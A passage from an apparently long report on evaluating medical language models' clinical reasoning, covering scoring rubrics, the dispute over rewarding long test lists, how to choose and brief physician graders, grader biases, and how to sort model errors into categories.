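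Jiang and colleagues say that nobody has tested whether graders using the rubric agree, whether it measures reasoning, or whether it is useful in practice. They suggest a trial with 10 to 20 cases. If the trial leads to new rules, researchers should keep the original scores, regrade all the affected answers, and then measure agreement on answers that nobody has graded before, since the trial cases shaped the new rules.

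### Whether to add the scores up

A total score makes models easy to rank, but it lets good marks in one area make up for bad ones in another. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, tested seven commercial systems on 32 real cases, mostly orthopaedic and chosen because specialists expected models to fail them. Doctors scored answers to the open questions from 1 to 5 on four dimensions, weighted 0.40 for accuracy, 0.30 for clinical reasoning, and 0.15 each for thoroughness and clinical relevance.

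An answer with scores of 2, 4, 5 and 5 in that order gets

0.40 × 2 + 0.30 × 4 + 0.15 × 5 + 0.15 × 5 = 3.5.

A 2 on this scale means "significant errors", so an answer that seriously misreads an X-ray can still score above the midpoint of 3 overall. The weights help, since a plain average would be 4.0. But even an answer that gets 1 for accuracy, which means "fundamentally incorrect", scores 3.4 overall if its other scores are all 5. Such uneven scores may be rare, because a doctor who finds a serious error will often mark down the reasoning too.

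Sharma and colleagues guard against this by having the grader decide separately, for each open question, whether acting on the answer as written would be acceptable care for the patient. On multiple-choice questions, a system fails if it picks the right option after misreading the image. Only 47 of 224 answers passed.

The verdicts do not always match the scores. On the open questions, 32 answers passed, but only about 26 had a weighted score of 4 or more, so at least six passed with a lower score. Sharma and colleagues also point to DeepSeek Vision, which had one of the better accuracy scores but tied for the fewest passes. It passed three open questions and the leading systems passed six, so this mismatch could easily be due to chance.

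The published averages also show why readers need the separate scores for each answer. Microsoft Copilot's averages on the four dimensions combine to about 2.89, but its reported weighted score is 2.58, possibly because the two figures cover different sets of answers.

A scale that adds up points without explicit weights still weights its criteria, because the maximum for each criterion acts as a weight. On the 18-point scale, correct expression is worth twice as much as considering other diagnoses.

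Jiang and colleagues make the total optional and offer sample weights, which they have not tested. In the set for diagnostic tasks, safety counts for 10%, so an answer with the worst possible score for safety and 5 for everything else would still total 4.6. They therefore add a safety flag that applies whatever the total. Case writers list the dangerous errors in advance, such as giving a drug that the patient must not have or sending an emergency to hospital too late. If an answer contains one, the grader raises the flag and copies out the passage. But case writers can list only the dangers they foresee, and Jiang and colleagues warn that an answer without a flag is not necessarily safe.

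Bokov and colleagues penalize invented facts within the scores. If a model invents an important fact, such as a test result, it gets 0 for factual accuracy, and any conclusion, differential diagnosis or plan based on the invention can score no higher than 1. If an answer bases all three on an invented result but is otherwise perfect, its average over the eight criteria falls from 3.0 to about 1.9. An answer with no invented facts that scores 2 on every criterion averages 2.0, so the average alone barely distinguishes the two, but a separate flag for invented facts would.

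| Scale | Points | Combined score | Rule for serious errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | 1–5 per item | Optional average | Separate safety flag |
| Bokov and colleagues | 0–3 per criterion | Unweighted average | Invented facts limit other scores |
| Bazoge and colleagues | 0–18 over six criteria | Sum | Lower marks within the criteria |
| Sharma and colleagues | 1–5 on four dimensions | Weighted average | Separate pass or fail |

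### The dispute over long lists

The best-known argument about a marking scheme for medical models concerns the five management cases in the study by Brodeur and colleagues. Physicians had written the scheme for an earlier study. In the published Science paper, the model scored 89%, compared with 34% for doctors. The model's score in the preprint was 86%.

In the letter to Science, allenlimd describes a question on how to investigate unexplained weight loss. It is worth 19 points across 22 items, and no item subtracts points. A CT scan of the abdomen and pelvis earns one point, and so does asking whether the patient can afford food. A doctor who orders three well-chosen tests will score far below a model that names everything. As an exception, allenlimd cites a question on antibiotics in which clinically wrong choices earn no points.

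Other scales in the study also do not penalise extra items. For a patient who turned out to have Crohn's disease, a bowel disorder, o1-preview proposed more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy. The plan scored 1 out of 2, the mark for a helpful plan. The same is true of the scale for differential diagnoses, the lists of diseases that might explain a patient's symptoms. In 101 cases that doctors had also attempted, the model put the right disease first 66.3% of the time and in its top ten 81.2% of the time.

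This shows that the scheme can reward long lists. List length probably accounts for some of o1-preview's 55-point lead, but probably not all of it. GPT-4 also tends to write long answers, yet it scored only 42% on the same five cases. If length were enough, GPT-4 should have been much further ahead of the doctors.

As further evidence, allenlimd says that the model's advantage was small or absent wherever the scoring called for focused judgement, such as on six diagnostic cases where the model did not differ significantly from doctors. But Brodeur and colleagues estimated that the model led doctors with conventional resources by about 20 percentage points on those cases, with an uncertainty range of roughly zero to 41. Six cases are too few to establish whether the advantage was small or large.

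The letter also objects that the doctors' scores came from an earlier publication with different graders. The criticism is fair, because stricter marking could explain some of the gap. The summary accompanying the letter overstates the difference when it says that the doctors in these comparisons answered different cases, since the five cases in the management test were the same.

Brodeur and colleagues concede in their discussion, as quoted in the letter, that existing tests "may therefore overstate the performance of AI models" on messier data from real clinics. This caveat concerns how tidy the cases are and does not answer the complaint about lists.

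Regrading the same answers could settle much of the dispute. Doctors could cut each answer to its first five tests before regrading it, or take off a point for every test they consider unjustified. Deductions would cause new disputes, because doctors disagree about which tests are excessive. The endocrinologist, for example, defended a hormone test that the official answer rejected. Jiang and colleagues instead tell graders to judge whether the tests suit the question, regardless of how many there are.

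### Scores, yes/no criteria and paired comparisons

Much of the trouble with long lists comes from adding up yes/no criteria, but the criteria themselves have advantages. "States that the parathyroid hormone is raised" is easier to judge than "reasons well", and when two doctors disagree, everyone can see what they disagree about. Doctors disagree even over criteria as specific as those in HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations. Someone also has to write new criteria for every case.

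Yes/no criteria do not record degrees of quality. Bazoge and colleagues used one for differential diagnosis and found it too crude. Some models dismissed every alternative by pointing to a missing symptom, such as ruling out meningitis because the patient had no fever. Others listed all the possible diseases and considered them one at a time. The criterion could not distinguish the two approaches, although a teacher would have given different advice on each.

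A single score from 1 to 5 shows how good a doctor thinks the reasoning is, and it lets the doctor give credit for a good argument that nobody thought to put in the answer key. But it doesn't show why the doctor chose that score, which was the problem with the endocrinologist's 2s.

In a paired comparison, the doctor reads two answers to the same case and picks the better one, as in the CLEVER study of John Snow Labs' models. The doctor doesn't need to decide what a score of 3 means, and a strict grader and a lenient one can make the same choice. The method could also distinguish between strong models that all score 18 out of 18. But it only ranks the answers. If both would harm the patient, the doctor must still pick one unless rejecting both is allowed. A doctor may also prefer the longer or better-written answer without noticing an error in it. The number of comparisons also grows quickly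 with the number of systems. Seven systems make 21 pairs for every case, so comparing all the ClinEdge answers would take 672 comparisons, three times the number of answers.

The choice depends on what the grades are for. A hospital choosing between two models for the same job could reasonably start with paired comparisons. To judge whether either model is good enough to use, it needs a fixed standard, which no single format is likely to provide. For the hyperparathyroidism case, a short grading sheet could have a yes/no line for the diagnosis, another for the hormone level, a score from 1 to 5 for how well the argument supports the diagnosis, with every point described, and a flag for advice that would delay treatment of a dangerously high calcium. The model's answer would get a yes for the diagnosis, a no for the hormone level, a low score for the argument and no flag, so a reader could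 tell what had gone wrong.

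## Choosing and briefing the graders

Even with a grading sheet like the one for the hyperparathyroidism case, doctors' scores can depend on their specialty, what the researchers tell them about the answers, and how they settle disagreements.

Yang, Ko and Woo (2026), in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, reviewed 71 studies in which people graded models' answers to health questions. ("Reliability" in their title means how far users can trust the models.) In 51 of the studies, all the graders were clinicians from a single specialty. Forty-seven studies had five or fewer graders, and 22 of those had only one or two. Most researchers used five-point scales or rubrics they had written themselves, and only two studies relied solely on an established instrument. Researchers' most commonly reported limitation was the graders' subjectivity. Some also found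 that graders had too little training, interpreted the same criterion differently or could not tell neighbouring scores apart.

### Four panels

Baş Aksu, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in endocrine practice*, asked six endocrinologists to grade four models' answers to 34 guideline-based questions and four cases about adrenal incidentalomas, which are growths found by chance on a scan. The graders agreed closely, with an ICC of 0.88 to 0.96. They scored the models about equally on the guideline questions, but on the cases they gave GPT-4o an average of 6.2 for quality and o1 an average of 5.0. Because the graders agreed so closely, one unusual grader is unlikely to have produced this gap. However, the gap rests on only four cases, and the six endocrinologists could share the same preferences.

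In *ChatGPT for diabetes education*, Abuzar, Rai and colleagues (2026) asked five endocrinologists in Navi Mumbai, India, to score GPT-4o's answers to ten common patient questions from 1 to 4. The graders knew that the text was AI-generated, had no answer key or guideline to check it against, and did not discuss their scores. All 50 scores for content accuracy were 4, and nobody reported a factual error, unsafe advice or a dangerous omission. Questions such as "What are the early symptoms of diabetes?" may be easy for the model, but generous graders would have given the same scores. The study included no weaker answers, which could have shown whether these graders would mark an answer down.

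Xie, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative performance of nine large language models on professional Parkinson's disease tasks*, used a stricter procedure. Nine models each answered 200 questions and explained their thinking. The researchers removed the models' names and shuffled the 1,800 answers. Two specialists in movement disorders independently scored each answer from 1 to 5 for factual accuracy, clinical reasoning and overall quality, and a third specialist settled their disagreements. On reasoning, the two graders gave the same score to 88% of the answers and never differed by more than one point. The third specialist therefore had to settle about 220 reasoning scores, but probably changed little by doing so.

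In *How Well Does ChatGPT-4o Reason?*, Dietrich, De Pellegrin and colleagues (2025) deliberately chose three cases with more than one accepted treatment: arthritis at the base of the thumb, a wrist fracture that had not healed, and carpal tunnel syndrome. Fifty-two Swiss hand surgeons and trainees scored GPT-4o's answers on their own opinion, without an answer key. Their scores for diagnostic accuracy averaged 2.9 out of 5, but nobody can tell whether the graders had found mistakes or would just have treated the patient differently.

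Agreement among the surgeons was poor, with ICCs from 0.11 to 0.25. For accuracy, this is partly because the three answers had almost the same average score, which left little difference for the graders to detect. The paper also prints the same averages for accuracy, relevance and completeness as for three further questions about the model's rationale, its comparison of options and its recommendation, so readers cannot tell which questions the figures belong to.

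| Study | Graders and answers | What the design protects against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baş Aksu and colleagues | Six endocrinologists, four models | One doctor's unusual standards | Preferences shared by the whole panel |
| Abuzar and colleagues | Five endocrinologists, ten answers | Graders influencing one another | Effects of knowing the source; errors that a guideline check would find |
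| Xie and colleagues | Two specialists and an adjudicator, 1,800 answers | Favouring a known model; effects of order | Habits that the specialists share |
| Dietrich and colleagues | 52 surgeons and trainees, three answers | Penalising a sound choice that differs from a key | Whether a low score means an error or a different preference |

### Who should grade, and how many

A grader has to know enough to notice an error. The paediatric endocrinologist in the detailed example had to look up the answer to case 75, and a general practitioner would probably have had to look up several more. There is little direct evidence on whether a grader's seniority matters. Dietrich and colleagues found no significant difference between qualified surgeons and trainees, but their sample was only large enough to reliably detect differences of about one point on the five-point scale.

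Doctors are also the wrong graders for some criteria. The endocrinologists in the diabetes study gave GPT-4o's answers an average of 3.9 out of 4 for clarity. The same text scored at university level on a standard readability formula, though patient leaflets should suit a reader in the sixth year of school. Afolabi and colleagues divided the grading more sensibly in their study of three models' answers to 30 patients' questions from an online forum. Five physicians scored accuracy, completeness and potential harm, while ten lay people scored ease of understanding and whether they could act on the advice.

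People with a stake in how a model performs should not grade its reasoning. McKinstry, Cameron and colleagues (2004), in *Leniency and halo effects in marking undergraduate short research projects*, found that supervisors who had worked with medical students differed from other markers by about half a grade when marking the students' reports, despite a detailed marking sheet. A developer grading its own model has at least as much reason to be lenient.

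A single grader's mistakes and preferences affect the results undetected. A second grader reveals disagreements, and a third can show which score is the outlier. Averaging several graders' scores also makes the result more reliable, but each additional grader takes time that could be used to grade more answers. The hand surgeons produced 156 gradings of each criterion for three answers. With the same effort, three surgeons could have graded 52 answers and shown much more about how the model performs across cases.

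When there are too many answers for every grader to read, researchers can divide them up. In *MedHELM* (2025), a broad set of medical tests for language models, 20 clinicians each scored some of the answers, with at least two clinicians per answer. The researchers then rescaled each clinician's scores to the same average and spread, so that answers would not end up with lower scores just because they went to a severe grader. This works only if the graders receive answers of similar quality, because rescaling also removes real differences between batches.

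### What to tell the graders

Researchers have to decide whether graders should see the answer key. Graders who don't see it can miss errors outside their own knowledge, but seeing it can make the right answer seem more obvious than it was, and an explanation that missed it seem worse.

Experiments on outcomes suggest that this risk is real. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, 62 supervisors of trainee general practitioners graded the trainees' diagnostic decisions in six ambiguous cases. Each case had two versions that differed only in the last sentence, which said whether the patient did well or badly. The same decisions averaged 6.26 out of 10 when the outcome was good and 5.25 when it was bad. A score of 5 or below meant insufficient performance.

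*Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome* describes a similar experiment with 191 participants, mostly emergency doctors. A bad outcome lowered their ratings of the care in three of four cases, but made no difference in the fourth, where the care had been excellent. This suggests that the bias is worst when the quality of the decision is debatable, as it was in several of the endocrinologist's twelve gradings. Both experiments tested how a patient's outcome affects ratings of human doctors' decisions. No one seems to have measured how much an answer key changes clinicians' grades of a model's reasoning.

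A team can use the answer key and still measure its influence by having graders score the reasoning before they see the key. The graders then read the key and record any revised score beside the original. A grader who lowers a score because the key reveals that the model misread a hormone level has corrected an oversight. If the key shows only that the examiners preferred another test, the original score may be better.

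Graders don't need to know which model wrote an answer, and researchers can usually hide this. It is harder to hide that a model wrote it at all. Abuzar and colleagues acknowledge that their graders' knowledge of the source may have biased the scores, but they had no blinded group, so the direction and size of any bias are unknown. Blinding can also fail, as it did in *Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists*. Clinicians compared messages written for therapy patients without being told who had written them, and they identified the source more often than expected by chance. They were much better at recognising the human messages than the model's. Asking graders at the end to guess the source takes little time and shows how well the blinding worked.

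The order in which graders read answers can affect their scores, because a mediocre answer may look good after a terrible one. Xie and colleagues randomised the order, as did Afolabi and colleagues. This stops one model from always benefiting, but any single score may still depend on what the grader read before it. Giving each grader a different order helps with both problems.

Before grading starts, the graders need to practise with the scale, as the specialists in the secondary hypertension study did. Yang and colleagues recommend showing them a sample answer for each score. Practice can reveal that graders interpret an anchor differently while the anchor is still easy to rewrite. It can also lead graders to copy the most confident person in the group, so the practice answers should not count towards the results.

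Having graders score a few answers a second time tests intra-rater reliability, which is how closely they agree with their own earlier scores. The CLEVER study of John Snow Labs' models did this after two weeks. If graders can't reproduce their own scores, some of their disagreement with colleagues comes from inconsistency rather than different standards.

### One impression and many scores

A grader who likes one thing about an answer may also score it higher on the other criteria, which psychologists call a halo effect. Scores on seven criteria would then provide little more evidence than a score on one.

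Clinicians who grade medical students show signs of a halo effect. In the mini-CEX, a supervisor watches a student with a patient and scores several skills separately. According to *Variability and dimensionality of students' and supervisors' mini-CEX scores*, six scores were so closely correlated that a statistical analysis found only one underlying quality, even though they covered skills as different as counselling and organisation. *Examining the nature of feedback within the Mini Clinical Evaluation Exercise (Mini-CEX)*, an analysis of 1,427 forms, also found correlated scores. Good students may be good at most skills, so correlation alone doesn't prove a halo effect.

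Grades of language models are just as hard to interpret. In the Parkinson's study, scores for reasoning and overall quality correlated at 0.75, but accuracy correlated with each at only about 0.33. The specialists may have judged accuracy separately, or the correlations may be low because most answers got a 4 for accuracy, which left little variation. In the diabetes study, the average scores for clarity and trustworthiness were identical on all ten questions. That could be a halo effect, or graders may have reasonably distrusted unclear answers.

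In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) had clinicians choose between two answers and score both on several criteria. They then tested how well the scores predicted the choices, using a measure on which 0 means no predictive value. Accuracy and harmlessness together reached 0.55. Length, clarity and completeness reached 0.59, and all the features combined reached 0.73. The combined figure is far below the sum of the other two, so the clinicians must have given high marks for safety and for presentation largely to the same answers. An experiment could separate a halo effect from real quality by planting one factual error in an otherwise unchanged answer and checking whether the clarity score falls. None of these studies did that with clinicians.

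### Long and well-presented answers

Clinicians tend to give longer answers higher scores. Xie and colleagues compared specialists' scores for answers to the same question, allowing for differences between models. An answer one standard deviation longer scored about 0.55 standard deviations higher for reasoning and 0.68 higher for quality, but no higher for accuracy. A longer answer may contain more reasoning, so the specialists weren't necessarily wrong to reward it.

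*MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,571 choices from clinicians who asked their own questions and compared two models' answers. The preferred answers were longer, with a median of 4,386 characters against 3,804 for the others. After the researchers adjusted for the models and formatting, length no longer predicted the choice, but bold text and lists did. Clinicians gave reasons for 153 of their choices, citing depth and detail in about a third of these and accuracy in only about a fifth.

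*CLR-voyance* (2026) shows how hard it can be to separate a preference for longer answers from a preference for a particular model. When raters compared its medical model with three others on spine cases, the longer answer won 98.7% of the decisive comparisons. The new model tended to write more exhaustive answers, so the raters could have been rewarding length, content or both. They spent a median of 13 to 18 seconds per case, which is not enough to check a long argument. On obesity cases, however, the longer answer won only 37% of the comparisons between the new model and GPT-5.

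Elhassan and colleagues conclude that clinicians' preferences are a poor guide to safety, and their data partly support this. The preferred answer scored no better than the rejected one for harmlessness in 46% of comparisons, but most of those were ties, and it scored worse in only 4%. Clinicians seldom chose the answer they considered more harmful, though they may have overlooked harms in both.

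The cleanest test of whether length affects grades would be to give clinicians the same reasoning in a short version and a padded one. No study in this report did that, and none separated the effect of fluency from that of content. Researchers can at least remove bold text and headings, report the length of every answer, and check whether a model's lead shrinks among answers of similar length. Cutting answers to equal length is riskier because it may remove some of the reasoning that clinicians are supposed to grade.

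### Settling disagreements

Graders can settle some disagreements by checking the facts. If one grader gives the hyperparathyroidism answer a 4 and a colleague points out the misread hormone, the first grader will probably lower the score. A discussion or a third grader can resolve such cases, provided the researchers keep the original scores. Otherwise the published results will overstate how much the graders agreed.

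The team should investigate and report every safety warning, even if most graders disagree with it. In the earlier study of diabetes treatment, a majority vote would have discarded any warning that only one or two of the five endocrinologists raised, although one doctor may have noticed a danger that the others missed.

Other disagreements are about values. Flory, Ancker and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model GPT-4 Compared to Endocrinologist Responses*, gave GPT-4 and 31 endocrinologists invented diabetes cases in which the best first drug was uncertain. The endocrinologists chose metformin, a cheap and long-established drug, in 31% of their responses, and GPT-4 in 12%. Metformin can upset the gut, and doctors use it cautiously when the kidneys work poorly. For patients with impaired kidneys or a history of gut trouble, the figures were 21% and 2.9%. How much risk of side effects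 to accept for a cheap, familiar drug depends partly on what the patient and doctor value.

When the researchers changed the prompt to encourage metformin, GPT-4 chose it in 25% of its responses, closing about two-thirds of the gap. The original figure partly reflected a default that a user could change with an instruction, so counting it simply as good or bad reasoning would be misleading.

An answer key would hide this. Suppose that most endocrinologists preferred another drug in every case and the researchers used the majority's choice as the key. GPT-4 would score 88% and the average endocrinologist 69%, even though the endocrinologists' own votes produced the key. *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules* compared chatbots with two keys, the option closest to the guidelines and the option most popular among endocrinologists. In April 2024, ChatGPT's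 answer matched the popular choice in only two of 12 cases. A team that uses one key should say which kind it is. Listing several acceptable answers avoids much of the problem.

Where doctors work and how long they have practised might also affect what they value, but there is little evidence on this yet. In *Assessment of Physician Preferences for Large Language Model–Generated Responses Across Geographic Regions*, Brooks, Blankson and colleagues (2026) asked 52 physicians to rank answers to patients' questions by GPT-4, Meta AI and verified physicians on Reddit. The physicians did not know who had written each answer. GPT-4's answer ranked above the human one in 118 of 150 comparisons, and human answers ranked last in every region and experience group.

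The smaller differences between groups mean little. Only one respondent was from Europe, and the paper gives two different averages for that person. Only nine physicians had more than 15 years' experience. Brooks and colleagues did not test the differences between groups statistically. Because the physicians ranked answers by overall preference, the study also doesn't show whether region or experience changes how doctors grade reasoning.

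### A protocol for a small team

Suppose a hospital wants to compare two models on 20 cases, which gives 40 answers. Three graders and one organising doctor could run the comparison as follows.

1. Recruit three practising doctors from the relevant specialty who have no stake in either model. If patients will read the answers, ask patients to score clarity separately.
2. Have the organising doctor write the answer key, including every choice that a competent colleague could defend, and a list of dangerous errors. This doctor does not grade.
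3. Remove the models' names, bold text and headings, and record each answer's length. Add four answers with a planted error, such as a raised hormone described as suppressed, to check whether the graders are reading closely.
4. Practise on five other answers. Compare scores, rewrite any anchor that the graders read differently, and then leave the scale alone.
5. Give each grader all 44 answers in a different random order, keeping answers to the same case apart. The graders score the reasoning alone and without the key, and raise a safety flag where needed.
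6. Two weeks later, have each grader rescore eight answers without seeing the earlier scores. Then ask which model they think wrote each answer.
7. Show the graders the key. They score factual accuracy and may add a revised reasoning score, but the original stays on the sheet.
8. Leave one-point differences alone and use the middle score. Discuss every safety flag and every difference of two points or more, and note whether the cause was a missed fact, a different reading of the scale or a different clinical preference. If it was a preference, report both views without forcing an agreement.
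9. Publish each grader's original and revised scores, the flags, the comments and the results for the planted errors. Keep the planted answers out of the models' averages.

At five minutes per answer, the first scoring and the repeats would take each grader a little over four hours. Checking the answers against the key might take another hour and a half. If that is too long, the team can remove some scoring criteria before removing a grader, because three doctors' scores on a shorter sheet would still show where they disagree.

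## Sorting the errors into categories

The small team's protocol produces scores, comments and sometimes safety flags. Someone then has to sort the errors into failure categories, or labels for the kind of error, to find out what needs fixing.

Errors still need to be sorted into categories when a scale's points are better described, because one score can cover different kinds of error. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), physicians rated the records of visits to Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, on four five-point scales with every point described. On the treatment scale, a 2 can mean an unnecessarily broad antibiotic, a small mistake in a dose or a missing referral. A dose calculator might prevent the dosing mistake but wouldn't prevent the missing referral.

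Their scale for investigations mixes two opposite errors. A 3 means the clinician ordered tests without good reason, and a 2 means a potentially helpful test was missing. The researchers counted only scores of 1 and 2 as clinically meaningful errors, so ordering too many tests could never count as such an error.

### Eight categories and how to tell them apart

Researchers tend to write their own lists of categories. The eight below cover most of what can go wrong in a written explanation of a case. The last column gives the smallest change that would correct the answer, because identifying that change is often the quickest way to choose between two labels.

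| Category | When to use it | What would repair the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Missed fact in the case | The case gives a relevant fact and the answer ignores it | Using the fact |
| Misread laboratory result | The answer mentions a result but gets its value or meaning wrong | Reading the result correctly |
| Misclassified risk | The facts are right, but the answer puts the patient in the wrong risk or severity group | Changing the group |
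| False medical statement | The answer says something about medicine that would be wrong for any patient | Correcting the statement |
| Failed recall | The answer lacks a piece of knowledge that nobody could work out from the case | Looking up one fact |
| Incomplete reasoning | Everything in the answer is true, but it lacks a step that the case supports | Adding the step |
| Wrong priority | The answer puts a less urgent action or a less likely diagnosis first | Changing the order |
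| Failure to ask for needed information | The case lacks a fact that could change the advice, and the answer doesn't mention the gap | Asking for the fact |

The grader can separate a false medical statement from a misread result by imagining a different patient. "Primary hyperparathyroidism suppresses parathyroid hormone" is false for everyone. "Her parathyroid hormone is suppressed" is false only for patients like the woman in the first invented case, whose level was raised. If the answer leaves out a fact about the patient, the grader should check whether the case contains it. If it does, the answer missed the fact, and if it doesn't, the answer should have included a question about it. If the answer leaves out a step, the error is incomplete reasoning when a good doctor could have worked the step out, and a failure of recall when the doctor would have had to look it up.

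By these rules, the error in case 49 of the endocrinologist's gradings is a misread laboratory result, and the error in case 71 is a misclassified risk. The error in case 27 is incomplete reasoning under the first prompt and misread results under the second. The sheet also needs an "acceptable alternative" label for choices like the hormone tests that the endocrinologist defended in cases 37 and 57.

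Narrower tasks allow finer categories. In *From Scores to Steps*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested models on 940 medical calculations, such as estimating kidney function from a patient's notes. They defined eight types of error, including missing inputs, wrong formulas, and mistakes in unit conversion and arithmetic. Two other types split the table's "misread result" category. If a model uses yesterday's creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function, instead of today's, that is an incorrect extraction. If it finds the right information but misjudges what it means, that is a clinical misinterpretation. Their example is a model that treats "trace ascites", a little fluid in the abdomen, as no ascites. This distinction would help a developer, because software that finds the latest blood test could fix the first error but not the second.

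### One error, four possible labels

In another invented case, a 19-year-old woman with type 1 diabetes has been vomiting for a day. Her blood tests show diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid caused by a lack of insulin. Her potassium is 3.0, below the normal range, which starts at about 3.5. A model correctly identifies the condition but wrongly describes her potassium as normal and recommends starting insulin at once. Insulin moves potassium from the blood into the cells, so her level could fall far enough to disturb her heartbeat. When potassium is this low, doctors replace it before starting insulin.

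Four graders could all find this mistake and each put it in a different category. One might call it a misread laboratory result, because 3.0 is not normal. A second might call it a misclassified risk, because the model overlooked how much danger she was in. A third might call it a wrong priority, because potassium should come before insulin. A fourth might call it a false medical statement, reading the sentence as a claim that 3.0 is normal for anyone.

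As with the rubric by Jiang and colleagues, the grader records the mistake once and notes its consequences. To choose the main category, the grader finds the earliest error in the argument and checks whether the later ones follow from it. "Earliest" refers to the steps from evidence to interpretation to action, regardless of the sequence of the sentences. Starting insulin would have been reasonable if the patient's potassium had been normal, so the misreading of her potassium explains the mistaken insulin order.

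| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Error number | 1 |
| Passage | "Potassium is normal at 3.0" |
| Main category | Misread laboratory result |
| Consequence | Wrong priority: insulin before potassium |
| Could it change treatment? | Yes, so the grader also raises the safety flag |

If the model had said that her potassium was low and still put insulin first, the main category would be wrong priority. If it had also recommended an unsuitable drug for her vomiting, that would be error 2, because correcting the potassium would not remove it.

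Wang and colleagues automated a similar rule. A model grader checks the formula, the values taken from the notes, the arithmetic and the final answer, in that order, and attributes the error to the first step that fails. This order suits calculations because each step uses the one before. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62.7% under the old marking, which was based only on the final number, to 43.6% under the new. Some of the lost marks were for right answers with faulty steps, but part of the fall comes from replacing a 5% margin of error with one that allows only for rounding.

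When categories have no natural order, the order in which a team tries them can determine its results. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, had twelve models solve mathematical word problems in eleven languages. A model grader checked each of the 1,546 wrong answers for several types of failure and found evidence of more than one type in half of them. Nearly all of these combined "collapse", in which the model identifies part of the problem and then drops or misuses it, with "drift", in which it starts correctly and then makes an error that spreads.

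The software assigned each wrong answer to the first category it matched. Collapse was the most common failure in all twelve models when the software tested for it first, but testing for drift first made drift the most common in eleven of them. Across all possible test orders, the share of failures labelled collapse ranged from 26% to 76%.

Medical categories may overlap less than these two, but a finding such as "40% of the errors were incomplete reasoning" still means little unless the researchers say how they chose the main label when more than one fitted. They can also record every other label that fits, report how many errors had more than one, and recount the errors using a different tie-breaking rule.

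### What larger studies recorded

In the Penda Health study, 108 physicians rated 5,666 visits by grading notes written by clinicians, not explanations written by a model. Some of the clinicians had AI Consult, a tool based on GPT-4o that warned them of possible errors during the visit. The physicians didn't know which clinicians had the tool. They gave scores and also marked every failure they saw on a checklist. The diagnostic failures on the checklist included a main diagnosis that was probably wrong, one that was more specific than the evidence allowed, and a second condition that the clinician had missed.

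In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Wrong main diagnoses, inappropriate medicines, missing tests and missing advice to patients were all ticked less often, and no type of failure was ticked more often.

The physicians also found fewer histories with key details missing, but that may partly reflect better record-keeping. For a baby with loose stools, for example, AI Consult prompted the clinician to record how often they occurred. Without the tool, a clinician who asked the mother but didn't record her answer would have looked careless. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

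*CLR-voyance* comes closer to grading model explanations. Four physicians checked its medical model's answers about hospital patients against lists of criteria and wrote 387 comments. The researchers then searched the comments for words that pointed to particular problems.

| Subject of the comment | Comments | Closest category |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's advanced age | 66 | Missed fact in the case |
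| Invented content | 37 | None |
| Medicines the patient already takes | 27 | Missed fact in the case |
| A heart attack inferred without evidence | 27 | None |
| Tangents beyond the question | 12 | None |
| Too much use of antibiotics | 10 | Depends on the reason |

The comments about existing medicines are the most useful for safety. The model often proposed a new drug without mentioning those already prescribed, so it could have overlooked a dangerous interaction. None of the eight categories covers invented facts about the patient. In 14 cases, the model described a 45-year-old man with a heart attack when the patients were women in their seventies. A team that expects such errors should add a category for them.

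The numbers in the table are much less reliable than the examples. A comment about the 45-year-old man could match the searches for both invented content and heart attacks, so one mistake may appear in two rows. The totals also include favourable comments, as about a fifth of the 149 comments found by the search for imaging concerned criteria that the answer had met. The totals largely reflect what one physician chose to write about, because that physician wrote either 275 or 343 of the 387 comments (the paper gives both figures), while a colleague who graded the same group of patients wrote only one.

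The physicians also disagreed about what counts as an error. The category for tangents comes entirely from complaints by the two family doctors, who graded cases involving obesity. One of them thought it "not the wisest" to order as many tests as possible when resources are limited. One of the orthopaedic surgeons instead praised long answers because "missing something is medical negligence".

The best source on stronger models' errors in endocrinology is *Benchmarking an Evidence-Grounded Clinical Intelligence Layer on the ESAP 2025 Endocrinology Examination* (Hosseinian, Shahneh and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used 120 questions from the Endocrine Society, which also wrote the paediatric questions in the detailed example. Mirror, a system made by January AI, scored 87.5%, while GPT-5.2 scored 74.6% and Gemini 3 Pro 69.8%, both with web access. On average, 62.3% of human test-takers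 answered a question correctly. All six researchers work for January AI or advise it, and they chose which errors to describe.

In one question, a man has stomach pain, a headache and low blood pressure a few days after a COVID-19 vaccine. A scan shows bleeding in both adrenal glands, which can stop them making cortisol. GPT-5.2 correctly recognised a rare immune reaction to the vaccine and chose immunoglobulin, which treats that reaction. The right answer was hydrocortisone, which replaces the missing cortisol, because the adrenal crisis was the more immediate danger to his life. This error is a wrong priority on the list above, and a grader who scored only the diagnosis would have missed it.

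Another example is harder to classify. A pregnant woman needs treatment for diabetes, and in an earlier pregnancy she skipped her insulin because she was afraid of needles. GPT-5.2 recommended insulin again, but the answer key gives metformin, a tablet. The paper attributes GPT-5.2's answer to rigid use of a general guideline. GPT-5.2 had taken her fear into account by suggesting that her partner be taught to give the injections, so this wasn't a missed fact, although it looks like one. A grader might consider the plan an acceptable alternative or think it too likely to fail again.

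Hosseinian and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 often failed on exact thresholds from guidelines, and that Gemini 3 Pro had trouble combining several pieces of evidence. They give examples of these errors but no counts. They do count Mirror's errors by type of question, and note that treatment had the highest concentration, with 10 of 15. But 73 of the 120 questions involve treatment, so about nine of the 15 errors would be expected there even if treatment questions were no harder than the others.

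Sorting errors by kind doesn't show how much harm each could do. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) sorted an AI system's errors by consequence instead. The system answered questions about the records of patients with myeloma, a blood cancer, and 33 of 469 answers (7.0%) contained an error that could change a clinical decision. Errors that would not change a decision and mistakes in the reference answers each had their own category. A grading sheet can record both the kind of error and its consequence, as the one for the potassium case does.

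### When the case leaves something out

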